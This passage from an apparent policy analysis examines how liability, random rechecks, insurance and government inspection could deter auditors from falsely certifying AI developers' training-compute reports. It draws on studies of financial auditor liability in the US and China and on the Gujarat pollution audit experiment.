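Personal sanctions such as a professional ban or prison can change the partner's decision, and they don't depend on how much money the firm has. At a 20% chance of discovery, the partner's expected share of the firm's losses is only $250,000. A ban that cost the partner $10 million in future earnings would add $2 million, making the expected loss slightly larger than the bonuses. A prison sentence could also deter the partner, though it would do little to prevent carelessness.

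Reinier Kraakman, a law professor who developed much of the theory of auditors' incentives in the 1980s, was more optimistic about large firms. According to Langenbucher's summary, he thought they were harder to corrupt because partners share income and liability and so have a reason to watch each other. That reason is weaker now that many firms are limited liability partnerships, whose partners generally do not risk their personal wealth over a colleague's mistakes.

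### Carelessness is easier to deter

The careless auditor faces a different choice, because skipping a check saves it only the cost of that check. Suppose reading the job log costs $30,000, 5% of compute reports are false in a way the log would reveal, and somebody discovers 20% of the resulting false certificates. If the damages were $3 million, skipping the log would cost the auditor an average of 5% × 20% × $3 million, or $30,000, the same as reading it. Any larger damages would make the check worthwhile, and at $50 million, skipping it would cost $500,000 on average.

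These inputs are guesses, but even if they are wrong by a factor of ten, damages of $30 million would be enough to deter a false certificate, and the firm could pay that much. The reckless auditor is closer to the knowing one, because it might lose the client by asking about the unexplained electricity.

The main obstacle to deterrence is that the lender and the regulator often cannot sue the auditor for negligence, so the auditor has little financial reason to read the log. Raising liability from zero to $5 million could therefore prevent more careless certificates than raising it from $50 million to $10 billion.

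### The dispute over strict liability

Legal scholars call auditors *gatekeepers* because they can stop some misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. In Kraakman's account, a gatekeeper usually gains less from the misconduct than its client does and has more to lose. The theory works best when the client cannot go ahead without the gatekeeper's approval. A client can go ahead without a compute certificate, so even an honest auditor's refusal may achieve little. Kraakman also worried that heavy penalties would make gatekeepers demand more checking than the risk justified.

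Partnoy (2001), in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, proposed that gatekeepers be strictly liable for any securities fraud damages that their client pays under a settlement or judgment. An auditor would be liable even if it had investigated carefully, but it could limit its liability to an agreed and disclosed percentage of the client's damages. If the percentage were 10% and the developer paid investors $100 million, the auditor would owe $10 million. Investors might treat a very low percentage as a warning. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, compared gatekeepers under such a system to insurers, who could pass on some of the risk in a reinsurance market.

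John Coffee, another law professor, would also make the auditor act as an insurer, but would set the minimum cover at a multiple of the auditor's highest recent yearly revenue from the client. The penalty would then rise with the auditor's temptation to cheat. If an auditor stands to gain one year's revenue and has a 20% chance of being caught, any multiple above five makes the expected payment larger than the gain. If the client pays $20 million a year, the auditor would need to be able to pay more than $100 million. The firm in the example has half that, so it would need insurance or more capital, and an insurer would want to know how it audits.

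Strict liability has an advantage for compute certificates because courts would not have to decide, before professional standards exist, what a competent compute auditor would have done. But under Partnoy's version, the auditor owes money only if the client pays damages for securities fraud, so the auditor would owe nothing if the false compute report led only to a regulatory penalty.

Assaf Hamdani raised a different objection, that auditors who cannot tell honest clients from dishonest ones have to charge both the same fee. Suppose ten developers want certificates and one of them is lying. If the expected liability for the liar's certificate is $10 million, the auditor has to add $1 million to each fee, so the nine honest developers together cover $9 million of that liability. If five honest developers then go without a certificate, the extra charge rises to $2 million for each of the remaining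 five clients. According to Langenbucher, Hamdani described three possible outcomes: honest clients leave while wrongdoers stay, the market unravels, or nothing much changes.

For compute, the cost that liability passes on to honest developers is a serious problem only for falsehoods that auditors cannot find. An auditor who reads the job log can see that a developer left out 28 days and refuse to sign, so honest developers need not pay for that risk. They might still have to pay for the risk that a developer has hidden chips. An extra $1 million would be a small cost for developers that spend billions, but it could matter to a smaller company or a university that wanted a certificate.

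Langenbucher objects to strict liability because the standards are unsettled, because it makes risk-averse auditors recommend more compliance work than the law requires, and because auditors are often not the party best placed to prevent the harm. She would rather have auditors publish their testing methods and standards, with a short certificate or score for each client. For compute, an auditor could publish its rule for counting reinforcement learning and the records it always checks, without revealing any developer's logs. A regulator could then see, before anything goes wrong, that an audit firm never asks for the scheduler's log.

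The disagreement over strict liability matters less for compute than for most AI audits. Liability for negligence already gives auditors enough reason to run a cheap check that would find the falsehood, as long as somebody can sue. If no feasible check would find it, strict liability makes the auditor pay for the loss but deters almost nothing. Strict liability would add the most deterrence between these cases, where the auditor could have investigated further but a court would struggle to decide how much further. Under any of these proposals, the firm's assets still limit how much it can pay, and therefore how much liability can deter it.

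### What happened when auditors' liability changed

Some of the best evidence comes from American states, which have changed their rules on auditor liability at different times. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) examined going-concern warnings, in which an auditor tells readers that a client may not survive. Auditors were more likely to issue these warnings about financially distressed clients in states where they faced more liability. Because states differ in many other ways, the study also examined two sudden cuts in liability, one from *Bily* in California in 1992 and the other from New Jersey's 1995 statute. After each cut, auditors became significantly less likely to warn about clients in that state, compared with clients in other states.

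This is good evidence that auditors respond to liability, but weaker evidence that liability makes them more accurate. An auditor that fears lawsuits can protect itself by warning about companies that are likely to survive. A compute auditor could similarly add so many qualifications to its certificate that the regulator learned nothing from it. Both changes also limited who could sue, not how much plaintiffs could recover, so they provide little evidence about whether enormous damages deter more than large ones.

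Other studies also suggest that liability affects how auditors work. In *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, Gaver, Paterson and Pacini analysed 3,107 observations of the reserves that private American insurers set aside for claims between 1993 and 2004. They expected auditors to insist on more cautious figures in states with stricter liability, and concluded that state rules affect auditors' behaviour. Temple University's *What happens when auditors are sued?* describes research by Barbara Su and coauthors, who found that greater litigation risk led to better audits and made it easier for clients to borrow. If the same were true of compute audits, honest developers might recover some of the cost of auditor liability through cheaper loans.

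Making the client liable may also work. Some states restrict auditors from using the client's negligence as a defence. *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* (Temple University, 2025) reports a study by Hyun Jong Park and colleagues of states that rejected this restriction between 2000 and 2015. Clients there took on more legal risk, paid higher audit fees and had to correct their accounts less often. Temple University suggests that clients take more care over their accounts when they face more legal risk. A developer already knows how long it trained its model, so a penalty for a false compute report could deter it without requiring it to investigate anything.

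Auditors' liability in federal court has fallen. Honigsberg and colleagues identified 504 shareholder class actions, with 540 auditor defendants, from January 1996 to June 2016. The table gives their figures for cases filed up to 2013, because few later cases had ended when they wrote.

| Cases filed | Resolved cases in which the auditor paid | Auditors' share of all settlement money |
|---|---|---|
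| 1996–98 | 77% | 17% |
| 1999–2001 | 70% | 7% |
| 2002–04 | 60% | 6% |
| 2005–07 | 54% | 7% |
| 2008–10 | 35% | 5% |
| 2011–13 | 38% | 5% |

Between 2002 and 2015, auditors paid about $1.9 billion in these settlements, or roughly 1% of the $179 billion they earned in audit fees. The $1.9 billion excludes their legal costs and claims in other courts.

Part of the fall came from *Janus v. First Derivative* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that only someone with ultimate authority over a statement makes it under the main securities fraud rule. Courts in some parts of the country had previously let investors sue auditors who were heavily involved in producing a client's false statements. After *Janus*, those courts became more likely to dismiss claims against auditors, relative to courts elsewhere, and settlements there shrank. The comparison rests on only about 50 cases. *Janus* would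 do little to protect a compute auditor, because the certificate is the auditor's own statement.

Severe restatements, meaning corrections that reduced a company's profit by at least 10%, fell from 124 in 2006 to 48 in 2015, even as auditors' liability fell. If lawsuits were all that kept auditors careful, these restatements should have risen. But the United States had also set up a public regulator of auditors in 2002, and its settled disciplinary orders rose from four in 2005 to 44 in 2015. Regulation may therefore have replaced some of the pressure from lawsuits. The data begin just after the 1995 reform that introduced proportionate liability, so they cannot show whether audits were better before it.

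The same data suggest that discovery rarely leads to payment. Of 793 severe restatements between 2002 and mid-2016, about 2% led to a class action against the auditor within a year, compared with 10% for the company's managers. Many of those auditors may have done nothing wrong, so 2% understates how often a truly bad audit leads to a suit. But even if one discovery in ten led to full payment, the expected payment in the example would fall from $10 million to $1 million.

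### Pollution audits in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat made auditors much more honest without increasing their liability. The state requires highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that factories were paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

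Independent engineers rechecked a sample of factories that still used the ordinary system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. A reading just under the limit was presumably less likely to attract attention than an implausibly low one.

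The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees;
- engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning the factory;
- in the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the rechecks.

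Under the ordinary system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the pollution limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the difference did not come just from hiring more honest audit firms. The factories, especially the dirtiest ones, then reduced their pollution.

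The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. The flat fee was also nearly twice what factories had been paying. Auditors could already lose their certification for inaccurate reports, so the rechecks may have worked partly by making that threat believable. Accurate reports also mattered more because the regulator punished polluters. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories at least once.

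In terms of the model, random assignment and central payment reduced G, because an auditor could no longer win or lose a client by what it reported. The rechecks raised p. Larger damages would have raised only D, and raising D has no effect once it exceeds the firm's assets.

### Rechecking compute certificates

A regulator could copy much of this for compute. Suppose it rechecks a random 20% of compute certificates, and a recheck always finds an omission like the missing 28 days. With the existing 20% chance of discovery by other means, the total chance rises to 36%. The expected payment rises from $10 million to $18 million, still less than the $20 million gain. Rechecking half of the certificates would raise the chance of discovery to 60% and the expected payment to $30 million, which is more than the gain from signing.

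There would probably be few enough certificates to recheck every one. If ten developers a year asked for one and each recheck cost $300,000, rechecking them all would cost $3 million a year. If that were too much, the regulator could start with reports just below the threshold. The false report in the running example gives 81% of 10^26 operations, which is in the range that Gujarat's auditors favoured.

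Assigning auditors at random would be a bigger change. The Illinois ban on result-based fees still lets a developer choose its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the developer. Developers would object to showing their training logs to a firm they had not chosen. A regulator could let each developer exclude firms with a real conflict of interest, and the regulator would then choose at random from the rest.

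In Gujarat, engineering colleges did the rechecks, and they were not allowed to audit the factories in the study. If only five firms could certify compute and they rechecked each other, each would have a reason to go easy on the others. A government laboratory or a university would be a better rechecker, although it would need staff who can read a scheduler's log and the legal power to demand one. It would also need to see more than the auditor did, because if it looks only at the same data centre, it will miss the same hidden chips.

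## Whether heavy liability drives qualified firms out

Audit firms have long warned that heavy liability reduces the supply of audits. This warning depends on four claims: firms cannot price or insure the risk of a huge damages award, they therefore turn work away instead of doing it more carefully, the firms that turn it away are the competent ones, and no adequate auditor replaces them. If any of these claims is false, heavy liability might make audits more expensive or change who does them, but it would not necessarily leave developers short of competent auditors.

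### Pricing and insuring a rare loss

Suppose a careful auditor still gets 1% of compute certificates wrong, somebody discovers a fifth of those errors, and each discovery leads to $1 billion in damages. The expected cost is 1% × 20% × $1 billion, or $2 million per certificate. That is almost seven times the $300,000 fee in the earlier examples, but a developer that spends billions on AI could pay it.

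Insuring the risk is harder, because so few developers would need a certificate. An insurer that covered ten a year at $2 million each would collect $20 million a year. It would need 50 years of premiums to pay one claim, which could come in the first year. It would also have to guess at the 1%, because there are no past claims over compute certificates. It would probably charge well over $2 million, limit its cover, or do both.

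Insurers have taken on new risks with little data before. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, cites satellite launches and nuclear reactors. American insurers covered reactors through pools from 1957, with many insurers each taking a small share of the same risk so that a single claim would ruin none of them. But the law behind these pools also capped what reactor operators could owe, so the pools are a poor precedent for insuring unlimited liability.

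Chinese auditors have passed on some of the cost of greater liability. A securities law that took effect in March 2020 doubled the maximum fine for a careless audit firm, from five to ten times its income from the work, and made it easier for investors to sue as a group. Guo, Li and Wang (2024), in *法律基础建设与审计收费*, examined 15,270 yearly observations of listed companies from 2016 to 2021. They expected the law to matter most to auditors that regulators had already punished, and found that those auditors' fees rose about 1.5% more than others' did. That is a small increase, and the data end just as Chinese courts made their first very large award against an auditor.

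### Refusing clients or taking more care

*Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions* (Laux and Newman, 2010) presents a model in which larger damages can make auditors *less* likely to turn clients away. The auditor in the model investigates a possible client before accepting it and sometimes rejects a good one by mistake.

If larger damages add $1 million to the auditor's expected costs, the auditor raises its fee by $1 million. But investors now expect to recover $1 million more from the auditor if the audit fails, so they give the client better terms worth the same amount, which offsets the higher fee. Larger damages also make the auditor work harder once it has accepted the client, which leads to better investment decisions and makes the client's project more valuable. The client will therefore pay extra to secure an auditor. Because the auditor has more to gain from the job,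 it investigates prospective clients more thoroughly and rejects fewer good ones.

Lawyers' fees, criminal penalties and lost reputation have the opposite effect, because they do not compensate investors. Stricter liability usually increases both damages and these other losses. Laux and Newman therefore predict a U-shaped curve, in which auditors reject the fewest clients under moderate liability and more under either weak or very strict liability.

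The model fits a lender's claim over a compute certificate better than an injured patient's claim. A lender that expects to recover money from the auditor can charge the developer less interest. The patient does not finance the developer, so the patient's damages would affect the auditor much as legal fees do. On this reasoning, heavy liability for physical injury would drive away more auditors than equally heavy liability to lenders. This is a problem because courts have better reasons to compensate the patient than the lender.

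Auditors leave risky clients. Shu (2000), in *Auditor resignations*, found that auditors were more likely to resign when a client's legal exposure increased or when the client no longer suited the auditor's business. The four largest American firms resigned from 210 audits in 2004, about 89% more than in 2001. Litigation was one reason, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had also given the firms a great deal of new work since 2001, so they could be more selective about clients.

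A fall in liability provides a better test. In *Stoneridge v. Scientific-Atlanta* (2008), the US Supreme Court made it harder for investors to sue accountants and other outsiders over a company's fraud. Brown, Heron, Levy and Zur describe the effects in *How Has Decreased Litigation Risk Changed U.S. Audit Firm Behavior?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The four largest firms became more likely to accept clients with a high risk of litigation and less likely to drop them, and they charged these clients lower fees. Auditors also issued fewer warnings that these clients might not survive, which the researchers interpret as a decline in audit quality.

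If these findings are right, the threat of lawsuits had been making the same firms choosier and more careful. A legislature that cut liability to attract large firms would then get more of them, but their work would be less careful. However, the financial crisis came in the same year as the ruling, so some of these changes may have had other causes.

An auditor's refusal is also sometimes a good outcome. If a developer will not show its job log, a regulator should want every competent auditor to refuse the work. Refusals are harmful when the developer is honest, and resignation counts do not distinguish harmful refusals from good ones.

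### Which firms leave

A firm with billions of dollars in assets has more to lose from a lawsuit than one with $50 million, so heavy liability could leave the work to firms with little to lose. Two findings are consistent with this. Shu found that clients that lost their auditors were more likely to move to a small firm as litigation risk increased, and the largest firms returned to risky clients after *Stoneridge*.

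But the firms that leave are not always the best. Temple University's *Auditors More Likely to Resign from Influential Clients* describes research by Jagan and Jayanthi Krishnan on clients important enough to pressure their auditors. The auditors that resigned tended to have smaller offices or lack specific expertise. Smaller offices are less able to protect their independence through measures such as peer review, so resigning may be their safest option. The research is about clients' influence rather than lawsuits, but a compute auditor would face the same pressure because its few clients would be very large.

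A firm's size is also a poor measure of its competence in compute auditing. Twenty engineers who have run training clusters may find an unreported reinforcement-learning job faster than a global accounting firm would. If heavy liability moved the work to the engineers, certificates might become more accurate, but victims might have less money to claim.

Large firms can also protect themselves without leaving the market. When American states began allowing limited liability partnerships in the 1990s, the larger audit partnerships and those with riskier clients were the most likely to convert. Their partners could then keep auditing with less personal risk.

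### After the Kangmei ruling

In November 2021 a court in Guangzhou gave Chinese auditors a good reason to leave the market. Kangmei Pharmaceutical, a supplier of traditional medicines, had falsified its accounts. The court put the losses of 52,037 investors at 2.46 billion yuan, or about $385 million (Caixin Global, 2021). It held Kangmei's auditor liable for the full amount, along with the audit partner Yang Wenwei and the managers who had organised the fraud.

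The ruling caused resignations mostly among company directors. The court had also made five of Kangmei's independent directors pay part of the losses, and within ten days independent directors had resigned from at least 20 other listed companies, according to Fortune's *A Chinese court fined five independent directors hundreds of millions of dollars* (2021). Li, Zhang and Shi (2022), in *中国特色证券特别代表人诉讼的溢出效应*, found that resignations rose significantly in the month after the ruling, particularly at companies with weak internal controls or a record of penalties. Over four months, independent directors also withheld their approval in more votes, apparently because some had become more careful.

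Audit firms did not leave in the same way. Guo and colleagues report that the number of firms registered for securities work rose from 40 in 2019 to 54 in 2020, 80 in 2021 and 103 in 2022, and that the audit market became less concentrated. These figures are evidence against a mass exit, but they do not show that liability is harmless. The new securities law also replaced official approval with a simple filing, which let many more firms in, and the better firms could still have dropped their riskiest clients.

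Official records give little evidence of whether liability drives auditors out. CICPA's *上市公司2021年度财务报表审计机构变更情况明细表* (2022), a list from the Chinese accountants' institute, gives the stated reasons why companies changed auditor. Only one of the first ten entries gives the old auditor's decision not to continue as the reason, and that auditor was PwC's Chinese firm. The others cite reasons like the end of a contract or business needs, which are too general to show whether liability played a part.

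A Chinese court had earlier made the firm BDO China jointly liable for a client's false statements. *Joint and several liability, litigation preconditions and audit quality* found that after that judgment, auditors became more prudent and their clients' financial reporting improved.

The authorities cancelled the registration of Kangmei's auditor, GP Certified Public Accountants, in July 2022, but the firm's collapse had begun long before the award. Caixin Global (2019) reported that two clients dismissed GP, then the largest audit firm in Guangdong province, in a single week in May 2019, after regulators started investigating Kangmei. It is also unclear how much of the 2.46 billion yuan GP ever paid, because Kangmei itself began compensating investors in December 2021 (Liao, 2021, *Kangmei Starts Coughing Up to Investors*).

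The directors' reaction may better predict how the people who sign compute certificates would respond than how the firms that employ them would. Yang was personally liable for the full 2.46 billion yuan. An engineer who faced that risk for a salary might well refuse to sign, even if the firm wanted the job.

### Replacing a firm that has gone

Laventhol & Horwath is the usual American example of an accounting firm destroyed by lawsuits. It was the seventh-largest in the country when it filed for bankruptcy in November 1990, with more than 100 lawsuits pending. Its management blamed the cost of litigation, although the firm also had heavy debts and a shrinking business. Menon and Williams (1994) found that its clients' share prices fell on news of the bankruptcy, which suggests that investors had valued the chance to sue the firm. The clients could still hire one of six larger firms or many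 smaller ones.

Large companies have fewer auditors to choose from than in the 1980s, when eight firms dominated their audits. Mergers removed three of those firms and Andersen's collapse removed another, leaving four. In Japan, the four largest firms audit about 60% of domestic listed companies by number and about 90% by market value, according to 月刊資本市場's *「令和４年版モニタリングレポート」のポイント* (2022). If a company cannot use one of the four because that firm sells it consulting, and cannot use another because that firm audits a close competitor, it has two left.

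After Arthur Andersen collapsed, groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce called for lower liability, amid warnings that a catastrophic claim could destroy another large audit firm. Congress did not cap auditors' damages, and the four remaining large firms are all still in business two decades later. In 2018 a federal judge ordered one of them, PwC, to pay $625 million over its audits of Colonial Bank, and PwC settled for $335 million the next year. But auditors' payments in shareholder class actions fell over much of this period, so the four firms have not faced the sustained heavy liability that the warnings were about.

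Replacement auditors can be stricter than the ones they replace. The Chinese firm Ruihua lost many clients after its audits of the company Kangdexin failed. *审计师变更与继任审计师稳健性* found that the new auditors were more cautious with Ruihua's former clients than with their existing ones. The difference disappeared where a client had followed its old signing accountant to the new firm. A regulator that lost a compute auditor could therefore have people other than the original signers recheck the certificates that auditor had issued.

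Governments sometimes remove a large firm themselves. In September 2024 Chinese regulators suspended PwC's Chinese firm for six months over its audits of the property developer Evergrande's main subsidiary, closed its Guangzhou branch and imposed penalties of 441 million yuan, according to King & Spalding's *Chinese Ministry of Finance and China Securities Regulatory Commission Issue Administrative Penalties* (2024). The regulators presumably expected other firms to absorb the work. If there were only five compute auditors, a regulator could be less confident that the other four would be able to do the same.

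### The supply of AI auditors in late 2026

There is no official count of the bodies that could audit a frontier developer. No firm holds a federal IVO licence, because the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. A 2026 Connecticut law lets a state department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot scheme. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it.

The likely candidates have different skills and very different finances:

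| Type of body | Examples | Useful experience | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global accounting firms | EY | Gathering evidence, formal opinions | Yearly revenue in the tens of billions of dollars |
| Technology assessors | Schellman, A-LIGN | Security controls and computer records | Fees from the companies they assess |
| Research non-profits | METR, Transluce | How developers build and test models | Largely donations and grants |
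| Product certifiers | UL Solutions | Testing against a standard | Largely fees from manufacturers |

The accounting firms could afford a $50 million award, but it would probably bankrupt a non-profit. Yet the non-profits may know the most about training runs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations lacking some of the necessary expertise use subcontractors or form consortia. The FRONTIER Act would allow this for IVOs, as long as the main firm stayed fully responsible. In a compute audit, an accounting firm could sign the certificate and accept liability for it while a small specialist read the job logs. The specialist would still need a contract that protected it from claims by the accounting firm.

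Brundage and colleagues list growing the audit market quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges in frontier AI auditing. They propose *safe harbours*, rules that protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, but they want to avoid leaving a gap in liability. Their approach is more cautious than the FRONTIER Act's near-total immunity for IVOs after a catastrophe.

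Audit firms seem keen to do the work promised in the White House accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but complains that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews. In the Federal News Network commentary, Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN also calls for rules for auditors. EY has published advice for company boards, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026).

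All three firms have a commercial interest. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and strict entry rules would keep out some of its competitors. EY can sell its services to the boards it advises. Still, firms that feared ruin would be unlikely to advertise for the work. Their advertising is weak evidence about how firms respond to heavy liability, because the accord creates no new liability for auditors.

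The accord's deadline of 31 December 2026 will also be a poor test of the supply of competent auditors. The accord does not define a qualified auditor, so all six companies could meet the deadline even if few competent auditors exist.

Insurance for AI auditors is also uncertain. Weil reports that the reinsurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018, that underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for chatbot errors, and that some cyber policies cover security failures caused by AI. These policies mainly protect companies that make or use AI, so an auditor would probably rely on its ordinary professional liability policy. In 2025 several American insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. A broadly worded exclusion could apply to an auditor's mistake about a training run, even if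 the auditor used no AI. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly whether to allow such exclusions, so that everyone knows who is insured.

A new scheme from the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, links auditing to insurance. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The tests do not measure training compute, but insurers could ask for a compute check in the same way.

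### A yearly report on the market

The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the market for IVOs. The report would cover how many IVOs have licences, whether they can meet demand, how independent they are from the AI industry and what keeps others out of the market. It would also recommend ways to protect IVOs' independence.

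The U.S. House of Representatives text does not state a reason for the report, but presumably Congress would need to know if no firm, or only one, had been licensed. Developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement", so the duty would never begin if nobody suitable applied. If only one firm got a licence, the one-year period would start for every very large developer, and that firm might have all of them as clients.

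The first GAO report would be due a year after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have at least a year from the first licence to hire an IVO. The first report might therefore come out before any IVO had finished an assessment, in which case its findings on capacity would be largely forecasts.

The report would also omit compute auditors that weren't IVOs. The phrase "barriers to entry" is broad enough to include insurance, but a legislature that wanted to test the warning about liability should ask for more detail. The GAO could record how many firms looked for insurance, what cover insurers offered and at what price, and which developers the firms had turned down as clients and why. It could then compare the quality of the firms that stayed with that of the firms that left.

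### Making developers buy insurance

Weil, a law professor whose proposal the Institute for Law and AI has republished in part, would deal with the problem by requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer, which would have its own capital at stake, would take over the role of the IVO. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not have to judge which models were safe.

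Weil objects to IVOs mainly because developers would choose and pay them. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop around for a favourable rating. An insurer also wants to keep its client, but it loses money if it underestimates the risk. Fire insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment.

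Weil thinks insurers could use training compute, among other things, to set premiums. Suppose an insurer would charge $60 million a year to cover the model in the running example at its true total of 1.30 × 10^26 operations, but only $40 million at the reported 8.1 × 10^25. The false report would cost the insurer $20 million a year, so it would have good reason to spend $30,000 on reading the job log. Insurers that cover employers for workplace injuries already do something similar. They estimate the premium from expected payroll and correct it at the end of the year using actual payroll.

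Such an insurer could hire a compute auditor and sue it under their contract for certifying a report carelessly. The auditor would then be liable to one identifiable client, which knows how much is at stake and can agree to cap the auditor's liability.

Weil acknowledges several of the proposal's limits. In an extreme catastrophe, the losses would exceed the insurer's capital, so the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. All frontier developers could also share the cost of a disaster that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do, and the government could cover part of the largest losses.

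Insurers could also refuse to cover a developer. If they all found it too risky, it would have to change its practices or stop, which Weil regards as the system working properly. But insurers could also refuse because they did not understand the technology, and then a careful developer would suffer too. The developer's policy would do little for the deceived lender, since it would probably exclude the developer's own fraud.

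### Government inspectors

A government laboratory could certify compute if no private firm were willing to. Weil doubts that governments have the expertise to supervise private verifiers, and suggests that if they did, there would be little reason to use private ones. This objection is serious for judging whether a model is safe, but weaker for counting operations, which a small team could check with the job logs and power bills.

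The inspectors could handle only developers that several private auditors had turned down, after asking each auditor for its reasons. They would have the legal power to demand logs from a developer that had been refused for hiding them, and a developer refused because insurers were nervous would still have a way to comply.

Fear of lawsuits would probably not drive these inspectors away, because federal employees are generally immune from personal claims over their official work. But if a federal inspector carelessly certified the 47-day figure, the lender would probably have no claim against the government unless Congress had created one. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for negligence, excludes claims arising from misrepresentation, and the Supreme Court has applied this exclusion to careless statements as well as deliberate ones.
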